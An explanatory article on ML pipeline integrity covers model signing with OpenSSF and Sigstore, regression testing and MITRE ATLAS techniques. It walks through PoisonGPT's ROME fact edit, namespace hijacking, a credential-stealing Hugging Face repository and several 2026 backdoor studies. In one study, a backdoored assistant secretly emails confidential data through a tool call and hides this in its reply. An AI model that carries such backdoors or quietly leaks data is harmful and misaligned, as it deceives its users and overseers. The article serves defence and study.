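# Integrity of machine-learning model pipelines: model versioning, behavioural regression testing and defences against training-data poisoning

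## What can be tampered with in a model pipeline, and three ways to notice

A machine-learning pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns data and code into a working model and delivers it to users. The model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit the data. Anyone who can alter the data, the training program or the weights file can therefore change how the model behaves. Such changes are hard to find by inspection. A programmer can compare two versions of ordinary software line by line and work out what a change does, but even a short round of further training can shift most of a model's weights at once, and no one can tell from the numbers what effect this will have.

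In security engineering, integrity means that a thing is still what its owners intended it to be. In a model pipeline, this applies to both the files and the model's behaviour. Each file should be the one the owners meant to use, unaltered, and the model should do what they meant it to do and nothing they would have refused. Much of the difficulty in this field comes from cases where the files are intact but the model behaves in ways its owners did not intend.

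### One model, from data to deployment

A bank that wants a chat assistant for its customers might download an openly available language model, fine-tune it (train it further) on the bank's own material, and put the result online. Every file the bank uses or produces along the way, whether dataset, code, configuration or weights, is an artifact, and each artifact has its own set of people and programs that can write to it. The case studies in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, show how large those sets can be.

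The bank's staff first build a dataset from old customer conversations, examples labelled by a contractor, and pages from the public web. The customers, the contractor's annotators and the owners of the web pages can all in effect write to this dataset, as can any employee with write permission on its storage. An outsider may not need to break in. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a page on a third-party website that republishes MITRE's catalogue, describes a 2020 incident in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an odd rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had run an original file through a tool that rewrites program code and submitted the many variants to a popular virus-sharing platform. The variants all had the same compile time, and some would not even run, yet they were still counted as members of the family. Any malware detector trained on the platform's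 samples would have been trained on these too.

Training also uses training code, its configuration, a downloaded base model and software libraries. The bank's engineers can change some of these, but the base model's publisher and each library's maintainers can change the rest. According to MITRE, an unknown attacker exploited this between 25 and 30 December 2022 through PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to the public Python package index under the same name as a component that PyTorch's pre-release version needed, and the installer fetched it instead of the real one. The package exposed sensitive information from Linux machines. MITRE records no altered models, but code that runs on a training machine can generally change whatever the training job can change.

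During training, the training program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. The training job, storage administrators and anyone who has stolen the credentials of either can write to these files. If training resumes from an altered checkpoint, the alteration carries over into later checkpoints and the final model.

The finished checkpoint then goes to a registry, a store from which other systems fetch approved versions. Only a few release engineers should be able to write there, but in practice access is often open. PromptRiskDB's *Poison AI Model* describes a 2023 exercise in which researchers at Trend Micro, a security company, found over 8,000 misconfigured private container registries (stores of packaged software) exposed on the internet. About 70% of them also allowed outsiders to write, and the researchers found more than 1,000 distinct AI models inside.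 The exercise shows how easily someone could have swapped a model, but it measured only exposure and found no attacker, so it doesn't show how often swaps happen. In the same year, a researcher using the name threlfall_hax impersonated real organisations with accounts on the public model hub Hugging Face. Employees of those organisations asked to join, and the researcher could then replace any model they uploaded.

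At deployment, serving software loads the model's weights, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model works on, and a template that wraps each customer's message in instructions. Operations staff and deployment scripts can change all of these files. If the model ships inside a phone app, anyone who repackages the app can change them too. Researchers at Microsoft found 54 apps on Google Play that were open to this kind of attack, including apps for recognising banknotes and authenticating faces. If a deployed model keeps learning from its conversations, its users can also add to its training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned this way in March 2016. A coordinated group fed it abuse, it began to produce abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of launch.

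### Digests, signatures and provenance

To tell whether an artifact has changed, engineers compute its digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and compare it with a stored value. A common function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same digest, and a changed file in practice gives a different one, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and no known practical way to construct two files that share one. The check fails if an intruder can replace both the model file and the digest stored next to it.

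A signature closes that gap. The signer creates it from the digest using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key vouched for exactly those bytes, though the signer may still be wrong about what the bytes do. Signature formats for models differ in how they tie a key to a person or an organisation.

Provenance is the record of which data, code and process an artifact came from. *Atlas* (2025), which proposes a framework for such records, argues that signing a model establishes its authenticity and integrity, but that tracing its full lineage takes additional mechanisms. The framework is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* counts the unclear provenance of AI models among the significant supply-chain risks.

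A bill of materials is one way to keep such a record. For ordinary software, this is a formal list of a program's components and the supply-chain relationships between them, according to a definition quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). PromptRiskDB's *AI Bill of Materials* describes the AI version as a list of all the artifacts and resources used to build a system, which can include the history of its datasets.

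### The attacks in MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives each attack technique an identifier, a definition and a maturity rating, which rises from "Feasible" to "Demonstrated" to "Realized". The identifiers change less often than the wording. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced a move to monthly releases in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, and in release 2026.07 MITRE rewrote the two entries that matter most for pipeline integrity. It also renamed one of them from "Poison Training Data" to "Training Data Poisoning", and many copies of the catalogue still use the old name.

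| Identifier | Name in release 2026.07 | What the attacker changes | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0018 | Manipulate AI Model | The model file or the components that ship with it | Realized |
| AML.T0018.000 | Poison AI Model | The weights, by editing them directly, by fine-tuning or by interfering with training | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0018.001 | Modify AI Model Architecture | The structure of the network: layers, or processing steps before and after it | Demonstrated |
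| AML.T0018.002 | Embed Malware | The file, which now carries malicious code | Realized |
| AML.T0018.003 | Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Templates, built-in instructions or tokenizer settings | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0020 | Training Data Poisoning | Training samples, labels, feedback or the way data is collected | Realized |

MITRE gives "Manipulate AI Model" its top rating for evidence, but the only sub-technique that shares this rating is Embed Malware, which attacks the computer that opens the file. Some model formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run on loading, and a model carrying malicious instructions may still answer normally. MITRE rates the evidence one step lower for changes to what a model has learned.

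Two of the entries overlap. Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) includes training a model on poisoned data, so a single attack can fall under both that entry, which describes the resulting model, and AML.T0020, which describes what the attacker did to the data. MITRE notes in the data entry that the effect may persist in the model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible, so an investigator who arrives late may find the behaviour but not its cause.

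MITRE added the entry on prompt construction on 31 July 2026. It covers formats such as GGUF, which can store weights and message templates in one file. An attacker who edits the template can plant instructions in every future conversation without changing any weights. A digest of the weights alone would stay the same, so the digest has to cover the whole file.

Several of these techniques can produce a backdoor, a behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular condition is met. The input feature that activates it, such as a phrase or a small pattern in the corner of an image, is called the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended. A model can have an attack success rate close to 100% and still behave normally on inputs without the trigger.

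### The defences MITRE recommends

MITRE attaches mitigations to its techniques. For poisoned training data, PromptRiskDB's copy, taken from a release before 2026.07, names five:

- an AI bill of materials (AML.M0023), to help users identify untrustworthy artifacts
- limits on publishing model artifacts (AML.M0001), since published datasets can become targets
- records of dataset provenance (AML.M0025)
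- sanitising the training data (AML.M0007), which means finding and removing poisoned samples
- validating the model (AML.M0008)

For Poison AI Model, PromptRiskDB also lists sanitising and validation, and adds code signing (AML.M0013). It gives a total of five mitigations for this attack but names only three, and a total of six for the other attack but names only five. Neither list includes access control, though MITRE's 2024 definition of that mitigation (AML.M0005) plainly covers both attacks. In it, MITRE recommends access controls on internal registries and limiting access to training data to approved users. MITRE also recommends checking the cryptographic checksum, or digest, of every machine-learning artifact (AML.M0014).

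Code signing is a mature technique and much easier to apply than validation, but PromptRiskDB's copy states that it only guarantees that no one has manipulated the model "after signing took place". The signed file still contains anything that went wrong earlier. Validation is meant to cover that earlier period, and MITRE asks developers to test for backdoor triggers as part of it. This is a sound aim, but a tester who does not know the trigger has to guess it or search for it, and the catalogue's short entry does not specify a method.

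MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to defences through the digital artifacts (files, processes, network traffic) that both touch. In August 2026, its entries for *Manipulate AI Model*, *Poison AI Model*, *Modify AI Model Architecture*, *Embed Malware* and *Poison Training Data* had no artifacts defined, and each carried an invitation to contribute some. A security team that looked up these attacks in D3FEND would have found definitions but no defences derived from them.

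### Three controls

In daily operation a team like the bank's can rely on three controls, each of which helps it to answer a different question.

Version control shows whether an artifact's bytes have changed. The team stores every version of every artifact with its digest and compares the digest again before use. Programmers have long done this for code with tools such as Git, and lakeFS brings Git-style commands to large data stores. If an intruder swaps a file in the registry, the comparison fails unless the intruder could also alter the stored digests. Legitimate retraining also changes the digest, so someone has to decide which changes were expected.

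Behavioural regression tests check whether a model's behaviour has changed. The team runs a fixed set of inputs through the old and new models and looks for unwanted differences. The bank might keep 10,000 customer questions for this and make the result part of its release gate, the checks that a new version must pass before deployment. Language models often vary their wording between runs, so the team needs statistics to tell a real change from noise. The larger problem is coverage, because a test can only reveal behaviour that its inputs trigger.

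File-access monitoring records which person or process reads, writes or replaces an artifact. The storage system keeps the log, and someone reviews it. This adds to access control, which sets in advance who may write but does not record what those people do. Monitoring covers only storage that the team controls, so the bank has no log of who edited a web page before its staff downloaded it.

A small calculation shows how much the first two questions can differ. Suppose the bank stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number and one weight is 0.5. If a memory fault flips its lowest bit, the weight grows by 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, and quite possibly no customer gets a different answer. If the fault flips the highest bit of the exponent instead, the weight jumps to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the model may well produce nonsense. The digest changes completely in both cases, and nobody could tell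 from the two digests which model still works.

Suppose an attacker puts up web pages with a hidden pattern in their text, and the bank's staff collect them with the rest of the training data. Training runs as planned, and the bank computes the digest of the finished weights, signs it, and sends the file to the registry and on to deployment. Every later check of the digest and signature succeeds because no one has altered the file since training. The access log shows that an approved collection job wrote the dataset and an approved training job wrote the weights.

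The regression tests pass too, unless the questions include the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary question in a million, a set of 10,000 ordinary questions has about a 1% chance of containing it. Once somebody discovers the poisoned pages, the bank can use the provenance record to find which of its models were trained on them.

### Sabotage, subversion and accident

An attacker who alters a model may want to sabotage it, making it worse at its job, or to subvert it, adding a hidden behaviour that serves the attacker while leaving its normal performance intact. MITRE's entry on poisoned models makes a similar distinction between changes confined to certain categories, topics or facts and changes meant to reduce performance generally. Changes to the architecture can serve either aim. An attacker can add pointless operations that increase the compute needed to run the model, or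 insert a small second network that takes over on chosen inputs.

The distinction matters because regression tests are far better at finding sabotage than subversion. Sabotage that causes a general decline shows up on ordinary questions, and larger declines take fewer questions to detect. A subverted model is designed to answer ordinary questions correctly, so a good test score is almost no evidence that a model hasn't been subverted. Some sabotage is also hard to detect, because a patient saboteur can keep the decline small enough to pass for noise or restrict it to a subject that the tests leave out. Tay fits neither description well, since its users changed its behaviour in public.

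MITRE's catalogue covers only adversaries, but many of the changes that break a model involve none. A disk fails, an engineer deploys the wrong checkpoint, a contractor mislabels a batch of examples, or a new round of training has an unwanted effect. An altered file's digest will not match the original's, whether an attacker or a faulty memory chip altered it, and a regression test measures the damage whether or not anyone intended it.

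The access log is the most useful of the three controls for telling an accident from an attack, though it can mislead. An intruder with stolen credentials leaves the same entry as the employee they belong to, and MITRE notes that legitimate credentials make adversaries harder to detect. The distinction matters because restoring the last good version is enough only after an accident. After an attack, the bank has to assume that the intruder reached other artifacts, replace its signing keys, and check whether the version it considered good had also been compromised.

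## An altered model on a public hub: PoisonGPT

A team like the bank's knows less about the downloaded base model than about its other artifacts. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the security company Mithril Security, showed how an attacker could exploit this. *PoisonGPT* describes how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 6 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin, who was the first human in space but never went to the Moon. It answered other questions normally. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the original.

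In Mithril's scenario, a school that wants a history chatbot downloads the wrong model because of a typing error. A press report in the AI Incident Database notes that the fake page for the actual upload warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but did not mention the upload, and Huynh later said, according to the AI Incident Database, that more coordination could have been useful. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril said publicly that the model was malicious. Mithril also had a commercial interest, since it was building a tool to certify where models come from.

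### Editing a single fact

Mithril made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* as a research tool for studying where language models store facts. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added random noise to its internal representation of "Space Needle", which made it likely to lose the answer. Then they restored individual internal values to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Across 1,000 facts, the values that mattered most were at the last piece of the subject's name, in the middle layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each piece of text separately.

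Each of these blocks ends in a matrix W, which Meng and colleagues treat as a lookup table. The block turns the subject into a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying k by W gives the value, a second list that carries what the model associates with the subject. To change a fact, the editor first finds a value v that would lead the model to the new answer. The editor then needs a matrix W′ for which W′k equals v, while the values of all other keys move as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

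W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so it is a matrix of rank one.

As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially returns itself, and suppose the editor wants the key k = (1, 0) to return v = (0, 1). Before the edit, k returns (1, 0), so v − Wk is (−1, 1). The divisor is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to the identity gives a W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1). The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k and still returns itself. As a side effect, the edit also changes what is returned for keys that partly overlap with k. For example, (0.6, 0.8) used to return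 itself and now returns (0, 1.4).

Meng and colleagues made 2,000 separate edits to GPT-J. The edited model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and on 99.1% of reworded prompts. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still correct, the model preferred the correct answer 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing. Huynh and Hardouin's claim that the model works accurately on every prompt except the target is therefore slightly too strong, but the side effects are small.

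### Why the benchmark barely moved

Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and the altered model on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and found that the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that a hub which screened uploads by benchmark would have accepted the altered model if it accepted the original. They are probably right, but ToxiGen is a weak test of this. It does not test knowledge about astronauts, and because they report only the difference and neither score, readers cannot tell whether either model performed well.

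A general-knowledge benchmark would have been a fairer test, but it would have been little better at detecting the edit. If one question in 10,000 concerns the first Moon landing, an edit that makes that answer wrong lowers the average score by 0.01 percentage points. A release gate could not use a threshold that tight, because harmless changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, often change scores by more.

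Meng and colleagues encountered this problem when they measured the side effects of different editing methods. One test checked an unrelated fact after each edit, and another checked subjects close to the edited one. The results below are for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| State of the model | Correct on unrelated facts | Prefers the correct answer on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
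| Before editing | 24.2% | 78.1% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact | 23.2% | 40.4% |
| After ROME | 24.2% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the score on neighbouring facts but lowered the score on unrelated facts by only one point. ROME did not change the score on unrelated facts.

A question about the first Moon landing would have caught PoisonGPT, provided that a wrong answer failed the model whatever its average score. The school could list a few hundred facts that its pupils must learn and reject any model that gets one of them wrong. It would also have to ask about each fact in both directions, because ROME's edits work in only one. Meng and colleagues explain that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". Mithril edited what the model associates with the phrase "first man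 who landed on the moon", so a question that starts from Neil Armstrong may well still have received a correct answer. Asking both ways also helps because the two answers would contradict each other.

Testing with questions works for the Moon landing because any history teacher would think to ask about it, but an attacker could choose a more obscure fact. The dataset Meng and colleagues built for their experiments covers 20,391 subjects. A tester would need at least one question for each, and more for subjects outside the dataset.

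Comparing bytes requires no such guesswork. In GPT-J the edited matrix holds about 67 million weights, roughly 1% of the model, and changing any of them changes the file's digest. Someone with both files could subtract one set of weights from the other and find that only one matrix differed. But the school has only one file, and if it checks that file against a digest published on the fake page, the two will match. It needs a digest or signature that it can trace to EleutherAI. It cannot check the model by rebuilding it either. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, even when the developer publishes everything, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. File-access monitoring would have shown nothing unusual, since Mithril wrote only to its own repository.

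### Getting the altered file to a user

Huynh and Hardouin call the misspelt name optional and easy to defend against, since it depends on a user's mistake and Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account. Some other attacks don't need a misspelling. In the exercise by threlfall_hax, the accounts used the names of real organisations, so an employee who checked the name before downloading a model would have seen the expected name.

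Exposed registries are worse in one respect, because in the many that Trend Micro found open to writing, an attacker could replace the approved model where the company's systems look for it. But the company owns that storage, so it can detect the swap using its stored digests and access log. Neither control helps much on a public hub, where someone else owns the storage and its logs.

Attackers can also take over the names of deleted accounts, according to the blog Hive Security's summary of work by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When a user deletes a Hugging Face account, someone else can register the same name, and any program that fetches the account's models by name will then download whatever the new owner provides. Unit 42 carried out this attack against models in catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. The usual remedy is pinning, in which a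 program requests one exact version by its commit hash, a digest that identifies that version. If an attacker takes over the name, the program finds no matching version and stops with an error. Pinning does not help if the chosen version was already altered, so a school that had pinned the "EleuterAI" model would have gone on teaching that Gagarin landed on the Moon.

### Code that travels with the weights

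In May 2026 an attacker used a lookalike repository for ordinary theft. It imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released the month before to find and mask personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the fake, describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script that came with the model. The script first printed fake training output as cover. Then a function named as if it verified a checksum fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and, on Windows, ran it without opening a window. Several steps later, a program on the victim's machine collected saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys.

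The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers are almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, all from 24 April, with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face has removed the fake filter.

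Testing the model's behaviour would not have helped, since a user who followed the instructions would have run the script before asking the model anything. A digest would have covered the script but not the command it fetched, which the attacker could replace at any time without touching the repository. Monitoring the user's own computer offered the best chance of detecting the attack. A program that loads a model has no reason to read a browser's stored passwords, and Hive Security lists sudden access to the folders that hold them as a warning sign. Monitoring could still have failed, because the malware tried to switch off part of Windows's event logging.

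Pickle files can run code when they are loaded, so an attacker who uses one does not need a separate script. Hugging Face scans uploads for such code, but according to Hive Security, two malicious models got past the scanner because their author had compressed them with 7z instead of the usual ZIP.

The safetensors format removes this danger by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file contains a header, which gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loading program copies the weights into memory without executing anything from the file. But the format doesn't restrict their values. If Mithril had saved its model as safetensors, the school could have opened it safely, but the model would still have given the false answer about Gagarin.

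Safetensors also doesn't cover anything outside the weights file. The fake privacy filter would have worked just as well with safetensors weights, because it relied on a separate script. Some models come with their own Python code, which a widely used loading library runs only if the user sets an option to trust it. Hive Security reports that InstructLab, a training framework, had that option permanently switched on, so anyone who used it to load a malicious model could end up running the attacker's code.

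Attackers can also hide backdoors in a model's chat template, as Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*. Another version of the paper, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, explains that these templates are small programs that run every time the model answers. An attacker therefore only has to distribute a package with an altered template, and needs no access to the training or to the servers on which the victim runs the model.

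### Cheap backdoors in 2026

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to everyone who asked, so the first pupil to notice could have exposed it. A backdoor is harder to notice because it stays inactive until its trigger appears. In 2026 several researchers planted backdoors in open models by fine-tuning them at low cost.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, first fine-tuned a model, as a harmless trial, to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when a user had told it not to. She then tried to add a backdoor. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models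 were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

A month earlier, in *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained a very small model, with half a billion weights, on about 200 synthetic examples. The training took only a few minutes on his own desktop computer. He set the model up as an assistant for a drug researcher. When a message contained confidential compound data, the model sent the data to an outside address through its email tool, then gave a helpful answer that did not mention the email. The tool was a dummy, so no data left the machine. Kaplan calls the model deliberately weak and gives no success rate, so his test shows little more than that the attack is possible.

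AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* has firmer results. Its author put a backdoor into five open models of different designs. They behaved normally on every other task he tried, but when he asked for changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, every output contained the malicious addition. In October, Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reported that the security company ProjectDiscovery had altered Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the altered model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI and encountered its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials.

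Some of these triggers occur in ordinary work, such as a confidential measurement or a file from the Linux kernel. *Poison with Style*, a 2026 conference paper, uses code formatting, which editing software often applies automatically. Its poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when that formatting was present, and their normal performance barely changed. Such triggers are easier for a tester to set off than a secret phrase. In AISLE's case, a single kernel task would have produced the malicious code, although the tester would still have had to recognise it as malicious. In Kaplan's case, a test that compared only the visible answers would have missed the theft, because it happened in a tool call. Kaplan recommends monitoring what a model does on the user's machine. His company sells such monitoring, but the argument holds up regardless, because an email to an address that nobody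 typed is visible even if the weights are unreadable.

These exercises show that planting a backdoor is cheap. An attacker must still persuade people to use the model, and the one malicious campaign described here, the fake privacy filter, relied on conventional malware. That agrees with MITRE's ratings, which put embedded malware a step above poisoned weights. This is not very reassuring, because an effective poisoned model might never be discovered. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that the industry lacks tools to detect tampering or backdoors reliably, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards.

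flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* agrees about provenance but objects to treating the problem as one of reverse engineering. What matters on this view is evidence that nobody has tampered with the artifact, together with a verified history and training that others can reproduce. The last of these is the very thing that Huynh and Hardouin consider practically impossible. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in guidance that Help Net Security describes, also put provenance first, and advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before they test a model at all. Their reason is that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

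This order seems right for models that someone altered after publication. BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, and a digest check would still have exposed the changes. But Kaplan remarks that provenance identifies who shipped a model, not what the model does.

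## Signing models: OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

To check whether a model has changed, a team first needs a reliable way to identify it. The registry should store each saved model as a new version, identified by its digest or commit hash, and never overwrite an old one. A good registry also links each version to the digest of its training data, the commit of the training code, the settings of the run and the test results. If the bank's assistant starts quoting wrong interest rates, staff can see how this version differs from the last and restore the old one while they investigate.

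Teams also give versions labels such as "latest" or "production". A label is only a pointer to a version, so anyone allowed to move it can change which model customers get. A model's name on a public hub is also a pointer.

### Names that change hands

Unit 42 was able to take over abandoned Hugging Face names, as an attacker could. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways a name becomes free. If the owner deletes the account, programs that request the model get errors until an attacker registers the name, so somebody will probably notice. In other cases, the owner first transfers the model to another account, for instance after a company merger, and deletes the old account later. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect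 stops and the programs fetch the attacker's model without any interruption that users could see.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, which offered Hugging Face models for deployment and marked them as verified. Some of these models belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, code that connects to the attacker's computer and runs commands from it. Once Vertex AI had deployed the model, they gained access to the container serving it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment.

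Pinning the commit hash would have stopped these attacks. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano also advise scanning the model, copying it to storage the organisation controls, and loading it only from there. This seems the better choice for the bank, because its own storage also gives it an access log. But when the bank eventually upgrades, it will need a signature to check that the new version comes from the same publisher, because a pin on the old version can't confirm that.

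### From a folder of files to one signature

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format for models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets together. The procedure has four steps, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the free program that carries them out, sets out in detail:

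1. The program computes the digest of every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files into pieces and hash each piece separately.
2. It lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as a statement in the in-toto format, a standard way of recording claims about software, and signs the statement. It then saves the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them in one separate file.
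4. Before loading the model, the user runs the program again. It checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If anything differs, verification fails.

Because the signature has its own file, the method works with any model format and leaves the model's files as they were.

The manifest also specifies which files belong together. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users can mix and match signed files. An attacker could then combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Signing the whole model as a single block would prevent this too, but anyone who needed only one part would have to download and hash everything. With a manifest, users can check just the files they need.

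The timing of verification matters because files in some model formats can run code as soon as a program opens them. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends that users verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

### Replacing one file of three

Suppose the bank's model consists of three files, and an attacker with access to the storage has replaced the tokenizer. The SHA-256 digests below are invented and shortened from 64 characters to six.

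| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the file on disk |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 41c07e | 41c07e |
| tokenizer.json | 9be2d5 | 03fa18 |
| model.safetensors | d7765a | d7765a |

The program finds that the second line differs and reports a failure. Deleting a file has the same effect as replacing one. After signing IBM's Granite 3.2 model, Red Hat removed its configuration file and ran the check again, and verification failed.

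The attacker could try to hide this by writing 03fa18 into the manifest, but the publisher signed a manifest containing 9be2d5, so the signature would no longer match. The attacker could then sign the altered manifest with their own key. That signature would be mathematically valid, and the bank would reject it only if it had told the program whose signature to expect. The program therefore has no default setting for verification, and users must name the signer or supply the key.

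Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes two more attacks available to someone who controls the storage. The attacker can delete the signature file, which defeats any system that checks signatures only when they are present, so the bank has to treat a missing signature as a failure. The attacker can also restore an older version of the whole model with the publisher's original signature. Every digest then matches and the signer is the right one, but the bank is running a model that the publisher may have withdrawn because of a fault. To prevent this, the bank can pin the digest of the manifest it expects, or require a particular model name and version in the signed statement. Kliukovkin says it is still an open question how to ensure that a signed version is also current.

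### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS leaves the choice of key to the publisher. The simplest option is a key pair that the publisher generates and keeps. Users then need a trustworthy way to get the public key, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything with it until all users stop trusting the key pair. Keeping the private key in a hardware device reduces the risk of theft. The publisher can also use a certificate, in which an authority that users already trust confirms which organisation a public key belongs to, so users don't have to collect keys one by one. The organisation must still guard a private key, often for years. Google (2025) remarks that the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a compromise.

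By default, the OMS program uses Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software that avoids long-lived keys. The signer's program creates a key pair to use once. The signer logs in with an existing Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the login provider issues a token identifying them. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the temporary public key to that identity. The program signs the manifest and records the event in Rekor, a public log designed so that entries can be added but not removed.

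To verify a signature, a user states the expected identity and login provider, for example a particular e-mail address confirmed by Google. The identity can also belong to an automated job, so a training pipeline can sign its own output without a person logging in. For a job on GitHub's build service, the identity contains the repository, the workflow file and the branch. A company that does not want to use the public service can run its own copy of Sigstore.

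Users can check that the log contains a signature without downloading the whole log. Rekor hashes its entries in pairs, hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and continues until a single digest is left. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the user's program recomputes the final one. In a log of about a billion entries (2³⁰), this takes 30 digests, or less than a kilobyte. The log entry also includes the time of signing, so users can verify a model years after the certificate has expired by checking that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.

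An insider who can log in to the release account can sign a model, and the signature will pass every check. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signing but does not prevent it. The record helps only if somebody reads it, so Sigstore's documentation asks signers to watch the log for their own identities. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it presents the log as a way to monitor signing so that a rogue insider cannot release models under the company's name.

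### Claims about how a model was made

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a publisher can sign. An integrity claim gives a model's digest. A provenance claim states that a certain process made the model from certain inputs, and a property claim states that the model has some quality, such as a benchmark score. Each claim is made "as attested by identity A", and users decide which identities to believe.

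The best-known provenance scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which began with ordinary software. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record contains the identity of the system that built the artifact, the build instructions and their parameters, the environment variables, and the digests of the build's dependencies. The record uses the same in-toto format as OMS. For the bank's assistant, it would name the training service, the commit of the training code, the learning rate and other settings, and the digests of the base model and the dataset. An AI bill of materials contains some of the same information but need not describe the steps that combined the components.

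The bank could use such records to refuse any model whose training data is not on an approved list. Each record needs a digest of the data itself, which is difficult for datasets that consist of web addresses. It also helps if the training service writes the record automatically, because an attacker who wants to hide an unauthorised input would then have to compromise the service as well as the signing process.

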